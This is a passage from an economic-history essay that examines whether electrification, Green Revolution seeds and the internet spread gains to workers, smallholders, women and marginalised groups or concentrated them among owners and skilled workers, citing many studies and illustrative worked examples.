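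Molinder and colleagues separated strikes by their stated cause, calling them offensive if workers wanted higher wages and defensive if workers were resisting a wage cut or layoffs. Offensive strikes rose by almost 10 percent and defensive strikes by about 3 percent. In three decades of Swedish strike records, they identified only two strikes that might have aimed to block a new technology.

Where the strikes happened is better evidence than what the strikers demanded, because workers who fear for their jobs may still find it easier to ask for a raise. Electricity threatened jobs mainly in farming. Agriculture's share of the population in connected parishes fell by 2.3 percentage points, while the labour force grew by about 11 percent and medium-skilled workers became a larger part of it. Farm workers did not strike significantly more often after electrification. Strikes increased in industry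 and services, which were hiring, and only in parishes that already had a lot of industry in 1900. Molinder and colleagues reason that employers there would have had trouble finding outsiders to replace strikers. Owners who had invested in electric machinery also lost more money each day it stood idle.

This evidence shows that workers in growing industries had become stronger. It is much weaker evidence that farm workers were content, because threshers had little to gain from striking against an employer who already planned to replace them with a motor. The margins of error for offensive and defensive strikes also overlap once the economists split the data by sector, so the contrast between the two kinds of demand is less certain than the contrast between farming and industry.

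The records count strikes but contain little information about whether they succeeded. Workers lost the largest conflict of the period, a general strike in 1909 that more than 300,000 people joined after the employers' confederation began a lockout. The defeat weakened many unions for years. A local labour shortage could strengthen metalworkers in one parish without deciding the outcome of a conflict between national organisations.

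The role of unions is also the least settled part of the income study. Incomes in connected parishes rose about as much where unions were weak as where they were strong. In the working-paper version of *Power for progress*, the economists concluded that electricity was "innately labor-supporting". The published article rightly drops "innately". The data on local union membership are patchy, and the comparison only tests the effect of local union strength. Sweden's metalworkers had won a national wage agreement in 1905, and around 1920 the country introduced universal suffrage and an eight-hour day. These changes affected both kinds of parish, so the study cannot show what electricity would have done in a country without them.

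### Norwegian jobs and foreign shareholders

In Norway, factories had to be built near waterfalls, so hydropower changed careers in the surrounding districts. In 1905 the company Norsk Hydro built the largest power plant of its kind in Europe at Svælgfos, to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. Aluminium and steel works followed elsewhere. Electricity's share of the energy used in Norwegian manufacturing rose from about 6 percent in 1905 to 80 percent in 1920.

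These plants were often in farming districts that had few skilled workers to hire. Leknes and Modalsli linked individuals across censuses and found that low-skilled manual workers were more likely to move up into skilled jobs in municipalities with hydropower than elsewhere. Based on this and their finding about the sons of unskilled workers, they think the new technology was skill-biased, which ought to widen inequality, but still opened opportunities at the bottom because employers recruited for the skilled jobs from a broad part of the population.

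Whether a skill-biased technology helps the poor therefore depends on who can acquire the skill. A farmhand could learn to run a furnace on the job, whereas a job that required a university degree would have gone to someone who already had one. Norway was also less socially mobile than Britain or the United States at the time, so even a few new opportunities could make a visible difference. However, the censuses recorded occupations but not pay, so Leknes and Modalsli could not measure how much better off the new furnace workers were.

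The profits went to the owners, many of them foreign. In 1909 foreigners owned 39 percent of Norway's listed manufacturing firms, 85 percent of the capital in chemicals and 47 percent in electricity production. Around 1905 many Norwegians began to object that outsiders were buying the best waterfalls. In 1917 new laws restricted private and foreign ownership and required owners to hand waterfall rights to the state after 60 to 80 years. Public authorities built more of the plants after that. Electricity had created jobs for unskilled men without these laws, but Norwegians had to change who owned the waterfalls to get a share of the income from them.

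### Cheap power in large and small firms

In American manufacturing, electric power's effect on jobs depended on firm size. Fiszbein and colleagues found that by 1920, being within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant had raised output per worker by about 10 percent in energy-intensive industries, relative to industries that needed little power.

When a county's industry was made up of relatively small firms, both output and employment grew, while in industries with relatively large firms, productivity rose but employment did not. The economists attribute the difference to how much competition firms faced. Suppose electricity lets each worker make 20 percent more and lowers the cost of a product from 10 to 8. A small firm with many rivals has to cut its price. If that raises its sales by 30 percent, it needs about 8 percent more workers. A large firm that dominates its market can keep its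 price at 12, doubling its profit on each item from 2 to 4, and make as much as before with 17 percent fewer workers.

The numbers are invented, but they show how owners' power over prices can decide whether a technology creates jobs. Fiszbein and colleagues mention that another economist, Miguel Morin, found large job losses from electricity in cement making, one of the most concentrated American industries. But Fiszbein and colleagues cannot observe competition directly, and large firms may differ from small ones in other ways. For example, a big plant may have had more labourers doing carrying work that a new layout could eliminate.

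Fiszbein and colleagues found that, across all firms and after allowing for initial conditions, electricity created more manufacturing jobs than it destroyed. The new jobs paid less on balance. Low-skilled workers became a larger share of the workforce and craftsmen a smaller one, and the labour share fell, at least at first. These findings support Damron's view of the owners but only partly his view of the workers, because he thinks electrified factories economised on unskilled labour. They could both be right if factories needed fewer unskilled workers per item but made so many more items that they hired more unskilled workers overall, without having to raise wages at the bottom by much.

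On farms, owners gained mainly through the value of their property. American farms got electricity late, mostly between 1930 and 1960. Lewis and Severnini, in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, found that early access raised farm employment and rural property values but had little short-run effect on other local businesses. Farm families gained more from running water and better homes than from higher incomes. A family that owned its farm kept the increase in the farm's value, while a tenant might pay for the improvement through higher rent.

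### Women's paid work

Electricity could have changed women's position by creating jobs outside the home and saving work inside it. Neither effect shows up clearly in American employment figures for most of the period when factories were electrifying. Gaggl and colleagues left women out of their study because only about 22 percent were in the labour force in 1910, and that share rose by just two or three points by 1940.

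Daniela Vidart, an economist at the University of Connecticut, argues that electricity did bring more women into paid work, but slowly. *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity* (2024) traces the effect through schooling. Electricity raised the return to education for women, so girls in places that got it early had a reason to study longer and went on to take paid work. According to Gaggl and colleagues, an earlier version of her research attributed a third of the rise in women's labour force participation between 1880 and 1960 to electricity. Such an effect would take a generation to appear, which fits the flat figures before 1940.

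Fiszbein and colleagues found no such effect in manufacturing, and suggest that women's new jobs were mostly in services, such as offices and shops. Heikkuri's *Did industrialization improve the skill composition of the population?* (2024) offers some support from Swedish censuses. It shows that women moved into more skilled work faster than men between 1870 and 1930, mainly by leaving agriculture, while manufacturing workers shifted from medium-skilled to low-skilled jobs. Neither result proves that electricity was responsible, since trade and transport were growing for other reasons too.

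Some of the office and service jobs did not last. Jayes and the economic historian Benjamin Schneider reviewed 114 studies of workers who lost their jobs to technology. Telephone operators are among the best-documented cases. Most American operators were young women, and automatic exchanges replaced them. Historians also describe losses in occupations such as domestic service, but nobody has yet counted them.

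### Did appliances free women's time?

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household technology made housework less exhausting but not shorter. Many of the first chores to disappear were ones men and children had done, such as chopping wood and carrying coal or water. Middle-class families that bought a washing machine often stopped employing a laundress, and the wife did the laundry instead. Families also began to expect cleaner clothes and more varied meals. The sociologist Joann Vanek's findings from American time diaries support Cowan's argument, showing that full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

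Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu took the opposite view in *Engines of Liberation* (2005). The share of married American women in paid work rose from about 5 percent in 1900 to about half in 1980. In the paper's mathematical model, households choose whether to buy appliances and whether the wife takes a job, and appliances explain more than half of the rise. The economists also cite a wartime trial in which a woman needed about four hours to wash a load of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with electric equipment.

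Vanek's figures describe full-time housewives, and by the 1960s many women with less to do at home had taken jobs and left that group. The laundry trial shows how much time a machine can save on one load, not how many loads a family washes. A better measure would cover all women, with or without jobs, and the economist Valerie Ramey assembled one in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009). She estimates that women of working age spent about 6 fewer hours a week on housework in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005.

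Most American homes had a refrigerator and a washing machine by 1965, well before most of the saving in time. Cowan seems to be right that appliances did not free many hours by themselves. Greenwood and colleagues may still be right that appliances were important, because they reduced the minimum time a household needed for housework. A woman who wanted a job could do the washing in an evening, while one who stayed at home could use the time saved to meet higher standards. On this reading, appliances made paid work easier to choose, but how many women chose it depended on their wages, their schooling and employers' rules. Ramey also found that men's housework rose by 13 hours a week over the century, so the division of labour at home changed too, though it remained far from equal.

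Later evidence from poorer countries shows that the effects of electricity depend heavily on other conditions. *Can Mass Electrification Still Cause Structural Change* (Hsu and Van Vuren, 2023) reports that earlier studies generally linked electricity to higher incomes and to more employment, particularly for women. Recent, carefully designed evaluations have found negligible effects on income, work or schooling. A woman whose village gets a power line may save time on chores, but she needs an employer or customers nearby to turn that time into income.

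### Immigrants and Black Americans on the factory floor

Rearranging factories also affected which workers employers were willing to put together. When teams had to coordinate their movements around a central engine, a shared language helped. At a fixed workstation with its own motor, a worker could do more of the job without talking to anyone. Benetti (2026), in *The Social Consequences of Technological Change*, examined whether this helped immigrants get jobs in American factories. For each of 51 industries between 1900 and 1940, she compared counties that had already joined the high-voltage grid with counties that had not.

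After electrification, immigrants' share of the manufacturing workforce rose, and the share of white workers born in the United States fell. The gains went mainly to immigrants from southern and eastern Europe and from countries where most people did not speak English or were not Protestant. Language and custom had held these groups back the most. The ethnic mix of the counties' populations did not change, so the result does not simply reflect immigrants settling in counties that got electricity.

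Benetti also checked whether employers kept the additional immigrants they hired in separate jobs. Within each industry, ethnic groups became more evenly spread across occupations, especially in jobs directly involved in production. The change was greatest in industries that had used a lot of energy and had large plants, where owners had the most to reorganise. Factory workers' neighbourhoods also became less segregated. Marriages between immigrants and natives increased modestly, but immigrant parents did not change the kinds of names they gave their children.

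A more mixed workforce is not necessarily a more equal one. An employer who needs less skill from each worker can hire people he would once have turned away, and may do so because they accept lower pay. Benetti's measures cover who worked in which occupation but not wages, so immigrants may have got factory jobs without closing much of the gap with the workers above them.

Electrification had no statistically detectable effect on Black Americans' share of factory jobs, in decades when hundreds of thousands of them were moving from the rural South to industrial cities. Benetti's account of the mechanism suggests a reason. Black workers born in the United States already spoke the foremen's language, so a layout that required less conversation removed no obstacle for them. Even in electrified factories, many employers refused to hire them for production jobs and many white workers refused to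 work beside them.

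## Did high-yield seeds help smallholders or landlords?

The Green Revolution introduced high-yielding varieties (HYVs) of wheat, rice and other crops. Plant breeders developed the earliest ones mainly at research centres in Mexico and the Philippines, with money from foundations and aid agencies. Unlike electricity, which reached a village only with a power line, the seeds could come from a neighbour. Nobody held exclusive rights to them, and farmers could save part of one harvest to sow the next, so a smallholder could get them almost as easily as a landlord. But farmers also needed water, fertiliser and labour to get the high yields, and some had far more land to sow than others.

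### Short plants, water and fertiliser

Nitrogen fertiliser makes wheat and rice produce more grain, but the tall varieties Asian farmers traditionally grew tended to topple over under heavy doses. Breeders crossed tall plants with dwarf ones to get short, stiff stalks. The new plants stayed upright and put more of their energy into grain and less into straw. Many also ripened faster, so a farmer with enough water could grow another crop in the dry season.

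Without irrigation, the seeds were much less useful. Plants take up fertiliser dissolved in water, so a farmer on dry land could spend a lot on fertiliser and harvest little if the rains failed. Deep water was also a problem in Bangladesh, where monsoon floods cover many rice fields and drown short plants. Orr (2012), in *Why were So Many Social Scientists Wrong about the Green Revolution?*, notes that the country's breeders worked for three decades without releasing an improved variety for deep water.

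*The Green Revolution Reconsidered* (Hazell and Ramasamy 1991) reports that in 1972–73, farmers growing high-yielding rice in North Arcot, a district in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu, spent 242 rupees a hectare on fertiliser, while those growing improved local rice spent 126. A farmer who switched to high-yielding rice had to spend 24 percent more in all (1,179 rupees a hectare against 948) and had 22 percent more left after selling the crop (1,468 rupees against 1,200).

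Many smallholders did not have the money to grow the new varieties and could not easily borrow it. Osmani (1993), in *Growth and Entitlements*, explains that banks preferred to lend to large farmers, who were more creditworthy and had more influence. Large farmers could also survive a failed crop. Until about the mid-1970s, researchers in South Asia almost always found that mainly large and middling farmers grew the new varieties.

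### The size of the gain

The American wheat breeder Norman Borlaug took short wheat varieties from Mexico to India in 1963. By 1970, farmers in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal had planted high-yield wheat on nearly 10 million hectares, and by 1977–78 it covered about two thirds of those countries' wheat land.

Countries that adopted the seeds early might have been growing faster anyway, so Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, looked at when each crop's seeds became available. The breeding centres released high-yield wheat and rice to developing countries in 1965, but successful varieties of sorghum, millet and lentils did not arrive until the 1980s. These dates depended mostly on how much breeders already knew about each crop, and very little on any one country's prospects.

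In 90 developing countries, the economists compared each crop's yields with those of other crops in the same country, before and after the crop's first high-yield variety came out. Good weather or a better government would have helped all the crops, so it would not distort the comparison. They then weighted each crop's gain by its share of the country's harvest before the Green Revolution to predict how much the country stood to benefit.

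High-yield seeds raised food-crop yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in developing countries would have been 17 percent lower in 2010. Their combined population would have been 223 million larger, because families had fewer children as they became better off. About a fifth of the income gain came from this slower population growth, which left a larger share of people at working age. The estimate that incomes would have been about half as high without any Green Revolution is much less certain. These national averages could hide very different gains for landlords, smallholders and labourers.

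### A village with one large owner

Imagine a village with eleven hectares of irrigated rice land. A large owner has ten of them, rents one to a smallholder for 70 a year and hires three landless labourers, who share the work equally, to farm the other nine. The smallholder owns the eleventh hectare and farms both plots with family labour.

With the old seeds, a hectare yields 2 tonnes, and a tonne sells for 100. Seed, fertiliser and water cost 20 a hectare, and the owner pays for 60 days of work per hectare at 1 a day. With the new seeds, a hectare yields 3 tonnes, the inputs cost 60 and the work takes 66 days. The table shows each person's yearly income in several situations.

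| Situation | Large owner | Smallholder | Each labourer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old seeds | 1,150 | 290 | 180 |
| New seeds, nothing else changes | 1,636 | 410 | 198 |
| New seeds, grain price falls by 20 percent | 1,096 | 290 | 198 |
| New seeds, rent rises from 70 to 130 | 1,696 | 350 | 198 |
| New seeds, owner takes the rented plot back | 1,740 | 240 | 220 |
| New seeds, daily wage rises by 30 percent | 1,458 | 410 | 257 |

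If nothing else changes, the owner's income rises by 42 percent, the smallholder's by 41 percent and a labourer's by 10 percent. The seeds work equally well on both farms, but labourers gain only a few extra days of work.

If many villages plant the new seeds and the price of grain falls by a fifth, people who buy food benefit. The owner earns slightly less than before, and the smallholder earns the same. A labourer who used to spend half his income on grain can buy about 22 percent more than with the old seeds, but he may not keep all of that gain because wages tend to follow crop prices. In *Food Prices, Wages, and Welfare in Rural India*, Jacoby found that between 2004 and 2009 pay for manual work rose faster in districts that grew more of the crops whose prices had jumped.

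The landlord can take all the extra profit from the rented hectare by raising the rent by 60. Taking the plot back earns the landlord even more and leaves the smallholder poorer than before the new seeds arrived. Labourers then get more work, unless the landlord buys a tractor.

Labourers gain most from a higher wage. In the last row of the table, a labourer earns 43 percent more than with the old seeds, compared with 41 percent for the smallholder and 27 percent for the owner. Wages rise when workers are scarce, and scarcity depends on jobs outside farming as well as on the harvest. Hayami and Ruttan (1984), in *The Green Revolution*, stressed that rapid growth in rural incomes required growing demand for labour outside agriculture.

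### What the critics expected

In the 1970s, many social scientists thought the new seeds would polarise villages. As Orr summarises their reasoning, only big farmers could afford the fertiliser and irrigation, because they controlled the cooperatives that were supposed to lend to small farmers. The big farmers would evict their sharecroppers (tenants who pay part of the harvest as rent) and farm the land with hired labour. Then they would replace the labourers with machines and use their profits to buy out their smaller neighbours.

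North Arcot was a good place to test these predictions because researchers from Cambridge and Madras universities had surveyed eleven villages there in 1973–74, when only about 13 percent of the rice land grew HYVs. Hazell and Ramasamy's team surveyed the same villages in 1982–83, when HYVs grew on over 90 percent of the district's rice land. There was a severe drought that year, so the team went back to five of the villages in 1983–84.

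In the five villages, real income rose over ten years by 18 percent for families with more than a hectare of rice land, 90 percent for those with smaller rice farms, and 125 percent for landless labourers. The gap between large farmers and labourers also narrowed in absolute terms, from 1,829 rupees a year to 1,166 in 1973–74 prices.

The increases are probably exaggerated, because 1973–74 was dry and 1983–84 was wet. The earlier figure for large farms also comes from only five families. Hazell and Ramasamy therefore built a model of the regional economy to estimate what the Green Revolution would have done in normal weather. In the model, farmers and labourers all gained about 30 percent. This supports their conclusion that labourers and smallholders gained proportionally as much as large farmers, though equal percentage gains widen the absolute gaps.

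The survey also shows why the critics were wrong about small farms. In the five villages, small farms had lower rice yields than large ones in 1973–74, but 27 percent higher yields ten years later. Small farmers had waited to see how the seeds did on their neighbours' land. Osmani adds that irrigated HYVs varied less from year to year than traditional varieties on rain-fed land, and that credit became easier to get. Some large farmers in Punjab borrowed cheaply from banks and lent the money to smallholders at higher rates. Critics called this exploitation, but Osmani thinks it helped small farmers buy fertiliser.

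The labourers' gains had less to do with rice. Pay for men's main farm tasks in North Arcot rose by about 20 percent in real terms, and pay for women's tasks by about half as much. The average farm was hiring fewer days of labour by then, partly because of pumps and threshers. Wages rose anyway because large farmers' families stopped working for others, some labourers moved away, and work outside the rice fields increased, including in dairying. So even in one of the most favourable cases, the seeds were only part of the reason labourers caught up.

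In Bangladesh, most of the predictions about small farmers also turned out to be wrong. By 2000, HYVs covered 64 percent of the rice area, and small farmers grew them on a larger share of their land than big farmers did. Orr thinks researchers went wrong partly because they relied on studies of one or two villages. Of 127 such studies by 1988, 65 percent were in five of the country's nineteen districts. In the well-known book *A Quiet Violence*, Betsy Hartmann and James Boyce described a landlord who used a new deep well to raise rents and buy his neighbours' land, and suggested that the same was happening in thousands of villages. A survey of the region a few years later found no sign of this outside their village's district.

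Big farmers still got a large share of the money. In a 1980–81 survey of 24 deep wells in north-western Bangladesh, big farmers made up 7 percent of the households using the water and received 33 percent of the income from irrigation. Small farmers made up 63 percent and received 26 percent. The average big farmer gained more than eleven times as much as the average small one. But big farmers worked 56 percent of the land and small farmers 20 percent, so income from the wells was distributed less unequally than the land.

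Orr acknowledges that land and income in Bangladesh became more unequal overall, although poverty fell. According to a national survey from the early 1980s, income inequality rose because of earnings outside farming, while irrigation reduced inequality. *Green Revolution and Redistribution of Rural Incomes* (Chaudhry, 1982) found that in Pakistan the Green Revolution narrowed the income gap between small and large farms, and between richer and poorer farming regions.

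### Why farms became smaller

Large farms did not absorb small ones in India either. Average farm size there has fallen since the 1960s. *Farming on the Margin* (Dwyer, 2024) estimates that where farmers adopted more high-yield seeds, the number of very small farms rose, while the number of large farms and the total farmland did not. Dwyer suggests that higher yields made it worthwhile to divide small farms further. In a simulation of the whole economy, however, the seeds reduced the number of very small farms by keeping food prices from rising, which would have encouraged even more people to farm tiny plots.

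The number of small farms can rise without smallholders gaining land. If a man divides two hectares among his four sons, the village has three more farms but smallholders have no more land. In the eastern state of West Bengal, *Evolution of Land Distribution in West Bengal 1967-2004* (Bardhan, Luca and colleagues, 2010) found that land per household fell while landlessness and inequality within villages rose. Immigration, land sales and the division of households outweighed the effects of the state's land reforms.

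In the long run, the critics may have been partly right about large farms. *Did the Indian Green Revolution Change the Farm Size–Productivity Relationship?* (Chandio and Bevis, 2026) followed more than 5,000 Indian farm households from 1971 to 1999. At first, smaller farms produced more per hectare. By 1999, the largest farms had improved so much that medium-sized farms were the least productive. *Did the Green Revolution Help Some Farmers More Than Others?* (Batabyal, 2025) reports that productivity was lowest at about two hectares. The change was strongest in the districts where high-yield seeds had spread most, and where large farmers had hired more workers and bought more machinery than medium-sized ones.

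Chandio and Bevis also found that the smallest farms may have become less likely to grow into medium-sized ones. Smallholders in these districts could earn more than their parents did and still be less likely to move up. This would not have shown up in the North Arcot survey, because it covered only ten years and large farmers there had barely begun to buy tractors.

### Bandits in landlord districts

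Some of those who gained least may have turned to crime. The political scientist Aditya Dasgupta combined estimates of HYV adoption in Indian districts with digitised crime records, and concluded in *Weapons of the Weak* (2021) that the seeds contributed to an epidemic of dacoity, or armed robbery by gangs. According to Penn's South Asia Center, his analysis of household surveys also showed that HYVs increased inequality within villages. Left-wing parties did not win more votes where the seeds spread, although Dasgupta has separately linked HYVs to the end of the Congress party's dominance.

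In a later version of the study, Dasgupta found that the rise in banditry was concentrated in districts where the British had collected land tax through landlords called zamindars. HYV use in these districts was not unusually high. *History, Institutions and Economic Performance*, a comparison of neighbouring districts, shows that farmers grew HYV wheat on a somewhat larger share of wheat land where landlords had not collected the tax.

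Dasgupta thinks the likely reason is that less of the gain from the seeds reached labourers as wages in the landlord districts. In the invented village, a labourer ends up with 257 if wages rise and 198 if they don't. Wages are less likely to rise if a few families own most of the land, because labourers have few other employers. In North Arcot, by contrast, most farmers worked their own land, and more than two thirds of the farms were no larger than a hectare.

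The wage explanation is plausible but unproven. Gangs may also have had more to steal in districts with rich landlords, and the seeds would have made those landlords richer still. Both explanations involve inequality, but only the wage explanation requires labourers to be paid less than elsewhere. A summary of related work from CAFRAL (2025), an Indian research centre, suggests the new seeds may also have fuelled religious conflict through inequality and labour market disruption.

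### Castes that rose and castes that did not

Caste is a ranking of esteem that people are born into. It runs from Brahmins, traditionally priests, to Dalits, whom other castes treated as untouchable and whom Indian law calls Scheduled Castes. Landowning never matched this order exactly. Jats, a farming caste of middling ritual rank, owned much of the best land in the north-western states of Punjab and Haryana, and other farming castes held a similar position elsewhere in India.

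These farming castes had the most to gain when HYVs made land more profitable, and many families spent the profits on tractors, education and businesses. A Jat farmer with twenty irrigated hectares could become far richer than a Brahmin priest or schoolteacher in the same village. However, these castes had begun to rise before the new seeds arrived. In the 1950s the sociologist M. N. Srinivas was already calling such groups "dominant castes", because they were numerous and owned much of the land.

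Few Dalits owned enough land to benefit in the same way. They make up about a third of Punjab's population, a larger share than in any other Indian state, but work less than 4 percent of its farmland. British colonial law had barred most of them from buying land. The Green Revolution benefited them mainly through wages, which Punjab's farmers kept down by hiring migrants from poorer states such as Bihar.

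Dalits did gain some independence. The sociologist Surinder Jodhka reported in *Caste and Untouchability in Rural Punjab* (2002) that many had given up the work traditionally expected of their caste and tried not to depend on Jat farmers. Some had built their own gurdwaras, or Sikh temples. More money and other kinds of work made it easier to refuse a landowner, which matters for esteem as well as income. But much of this independence came from leaving the farms, and it had not given Dalits land.

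*Land Inequality in India* (2026), a World Inequality Lab paper, finds that land is more unequally distributed in places with larger historically marginalised populations, and also in places better suited to farming, because large holdings there are larger. According to the paper's figures, reported in Rediff's *Rural India's Land Inequality* (2026), the top 10 percent of rural households own 44 percent of the land, and 46 percent of households own none. Landlessness is more common where more Dalits and members of Scheduled Tribes live.

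These figures describe a caste ranking much older than HYVs, so they cannot show whether the seeds made it worse, only that half a century of higher yields has not removed it. Hazell and Ramasamy's income figures are for large farmers, small farmers and labourers, so they don't show whether Dalit labourers' pay rose as much as that of higher-caste labourers.

### Rice countries and cassava countries

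A country's gains also depended on which crops it grew. If HYVs raise rice yields by 60 percent and cassava yields by 10 percent, a country whose harvest was 80 percent rice and 20 percent cassava gains 50 percent, and one with the opposite mix gains 20 percent. Many African countries were closer to the second case, since they depended on cassava, sorghum and millet. The new seeds therefore probably helped much of Asia catch up with rich countries but left much of Africa further behind Asia.

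Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay in the arrival of high-yield seeds would have cost the average developing country $1,273 per person in 2010, but only $392 in today's least developed countries. The absolute gap between the poorest countries and the rest of the developing world therefore grew, though the poorest did not necessarily benefit less in proportion, because $392 is 17 percent of an income of about $2,300.

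Regions within India also gained unequally, because the first high-yield varieties did best in irrigated areas such as Punjab. Moscona (2019), in *Agricultural Development and Structural Change, Within and Across Countries*, used differences in local growing conditions to isolate the effect of the seeds. Indian districts where farm productivity grew faster gained income and agricultural jobs, but had fewer manufacturing jobs and less urban growth. When yields rise, a whole country needs fewer farmers to feed itself, so people can move to better-paid work, but a district that can sell grain to the rest of India has a reason to keep more people on the farm.

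Farmers without irrigation could lose even if they kept their land and nobody raised their rent. Suppose a farmer still plants the old seeds on two hectares of dry land, with the same yields and costs as in the invented village. When the price of grain falls by a fifth because irrigated farms produce more, that farmer's income falls from 360 to 280.

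## Did the internet spread opportunity or concentrate it?

Farmers could copy high-yielding seeds for almost nothing, but not the land and water they needed to profit from them. In the 1990s many people expected the internet to avoid that kind of limit. Anyone with a computer and a telephone line could publish worldwide, and readers could get for free what encyclopaedias and newspapers had sold them. Editors, record companies and broadcasters would no longer decide whose work reached the public. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, who wrote songs for the Grateful Dead, declared that he and others were creating a world "that all may enter without privilege or prejudice". Ten years later, in *The Long Tail*, the journalist Chris Anderson predicted that sales would shift from a few hits to a vast number of niche products because online shops have unlimited shelf space.

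Access to information has since spread about as widely as the optimists hoped. The effect on earnings has depended on country and schooling, and a small minority of creators still gets most of the attention.

### What became free

More than 60 percent of the world's population is now online. The share is about 30 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, 38 percent in South Asia, 69 percent in East Asia and 73 percent in Latin America, according to *The Economic Impact of Internet Connectivity in Developing Countries* (Hjort and Tian, 2025), a review of 153 studies. Hjort and Tian also cite an estimate that the internet will reach nearly everyone about three times faster than steam power and electricity did.

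A bus driver with internet access uses the same search engine, maps and encyclopaedia as a billionaire. In 2019 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers estimated that the median American user would want about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. National income figures include little of this benefit because users pay nothing. If free services are worth $5,000 a year to everyone, the ratio between the living standards of two people on $20,000 and $200,000 falls from 10 to 8.2, while the gap stays at $180,000. This gain is more equal than most economic growth, which widens the gap.

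Free information has reduced citizens' trust in some governments and led others to censor it, but its economic value depends on how people use it. In an experiment in Malawi, students who got access to Wikipedia did better in tests, especially weaker students. In Peru, families used home internet connections mainly for entertainment, and children's school results did not improve. The largest gains came from a Chinese programme that gave more than 100 million rural pupils lessons from urban teachers as well as a satellite connection. Hjort and Tian report that it narrowed the urban-rural gap in schooling by 21 percent and in earnings by 78 percent.

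### Norwegian wages

Norway has some of the best evidence on pay. In the late 1990s its parliament decided to bring broadband to every area at a uniform price. Because money was limited and cables had to get past mountains and fjords, some of the country's 428 municipalities got broadband years before others. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) treated this as a natural experiment, comparing changes in pay and employment between 2001 and 2007 in places where coverage grew quickly and places where it grew slowly. Towns got broadband somewhat earlier at first, but otherwise the timing had little to do with a municipality's industries or how fast its wages had been rising.

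When the share of households that could get broadband rose by 10 percentage points, the pay of people with a college degree rose by about 0.2 percent, and more of them had jobs. By 2007, broadband had raised graduates' pay by an estimated 1.8 percent and lowered everyone else's by an estimated 0.6 percent. The loss is statistically significant only for people who had not finished high school. Full coverage lowered their pay by about 1.1 percent but had no clear effect on their chance of having a job.

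These effects are small, but so was the change in the pay gap over the same years. A typical Norwegian graduate earned about 27 percent more per hour than a typical non-graduate in 2001 and about 30 percent more in 2007. Without the estimated effects of broadband, the 2007 figure would still have been about 27 percent. This calculation is rough because the mix of people in each group also changed, but it suggests broadband could account for most of the widening.

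Akerman and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks people did. Broadband seems to have helped people who solved problems and handled complex information at work, and to have replaced people who did routine tasks. Firms that already had many graduates and computers adopted it fastest.

Owners also gained, as they had in North Carolina's electrified factories. In the short run, skilled workers received only about a fifth of the increase in their contribution to output as higher pay.

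### French cleaners

Broadband also changed where people worked. Firms can contract out cleaning or computer support more easily when they can exchange orders and schedules with contractors online. Bergeaud, Malgouyres and colleagues (2020), in *Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing*, studied French cities as broadband reached them, mostly between 2000 and 2007. As in Norway, pay rose faster in high-skilled occupations. Cleaners and IT specialists became more concentrated in firms that specialised in their kind of work, and workplaces employed a narrower mix of occupations.

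High-skilled workers tended to earn more after moving to a contractor, and low-skilled workers tended to earn less. One reason for the lower pay is that profitable firms often pay all their staff above the market rate, while contract workers at such firms get only about half of this premium, according to research that Bergeaud and colleagues cite. If a bank pays its own cleaners 1,200 a month when the market rate is 1,000, a contractor's cleaner doing the same job might get 1,100. An IT specialist is more likely than a cleaner to have chosen the move.

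Bergeaud and colleagues call their evidence on pay suggestive. It covers all moves to contractors, whether or not broadband caused them, so it does not show how much of the cleaners' loss was due to the internet. Even so, looking only at pay within each firm would miss the loss, because the cleaners are no longer on the bank's payroll.

### Faster cables in poorer countries

People with little schooling have done better in much of the developing world. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, used the gradual arrival of undersea cables on Africa's coast to study twelve countries. Employment rose in places that got faster connections, including among less educated people, and so did average incomes. More firms started up, and existing ones exported more. Hjort and Poulsen found little or no sign that connected places had taken jobs from other places.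 Higher-skilled occupations drove the overall rise in employment but accounted for less of the gains among less educated people.

Other results vary widely. In a sample of 38 poor countries, manufacturers that used the internet more took on production workers faster than other staff. In Tanzania, mobile broadband mainly benefited young, educated men. A Uruguayan programme that gave families laptops raised the incomes of below-median households by 27 percent. In Brazil, broadband raised wages by 2.2 percent on average without widening the gaps among ordinary employees, although senior staff gained more. *Wired for Work* (2025), from IFC, the World Bank's private investment arm, also lists research linking mobile internet in Africa to a shift from informal to formal jobs.

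Having a job is an incomplete measure of rank. In a study of 14 low- and middle-income countries, 3G mobile networks raised the share of women in the labour force by 4.9 percentage points, from 39 percent, while men's share barely changed. But many of these women went into unpaid farm work or started small businesses, while men left unpaid farm work to run their own small farms.

Hjort and Tian conclude that how much the internet favours skilled workers depends heavily on the setting. A plausible reason for the contrast with Norway is that Norwegian firms already employed many people in routine jobs that broadband could replace. In much of Africa, faster connections helped create new firms.

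### Why the largest seller keeps growing

Each extra copy of a newspaper needs paper, ink and delivery, but an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to distribute. If two companies each spend 10 million writing similar programs, and the first has 10 million customers while the second has 100,000, the program costs the first company 1 per customer and the second 100. At a price of 5, the first makes a profit of 40 million and the second loses 9.5 million.

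Network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join, help the leader further. Someone whose friends include 40 users of one messaging app and 5 users of another will probably choose the first, even if the second works better. That choice makes the first app more useful to their friends. Buyers and sellers gather in the same marketplace for the same reason. People can still use several apps, which gives a rival some chance to grow.

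The internet can also favour big companies outside the software industry. Shoppers who can compare prices in seconds buy more from whoever offers the best value. To track its stock and suppliers, Walmart built computer systems that smaller shops could hardly have afforded.

### Superstar firms and the labour share

Economists call the companies that win these contests superstar firms. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that the growth of these firms explains much of the fall in the share of American income that goes to workers. In their model, the labour share of a firm's output falls as its markup (its price divided by the cost of making one more unit) rises. If workers would receive 66 percent at a markup of 1, they would receive 60 percent at 1.1 and 40 percent at 1.65.

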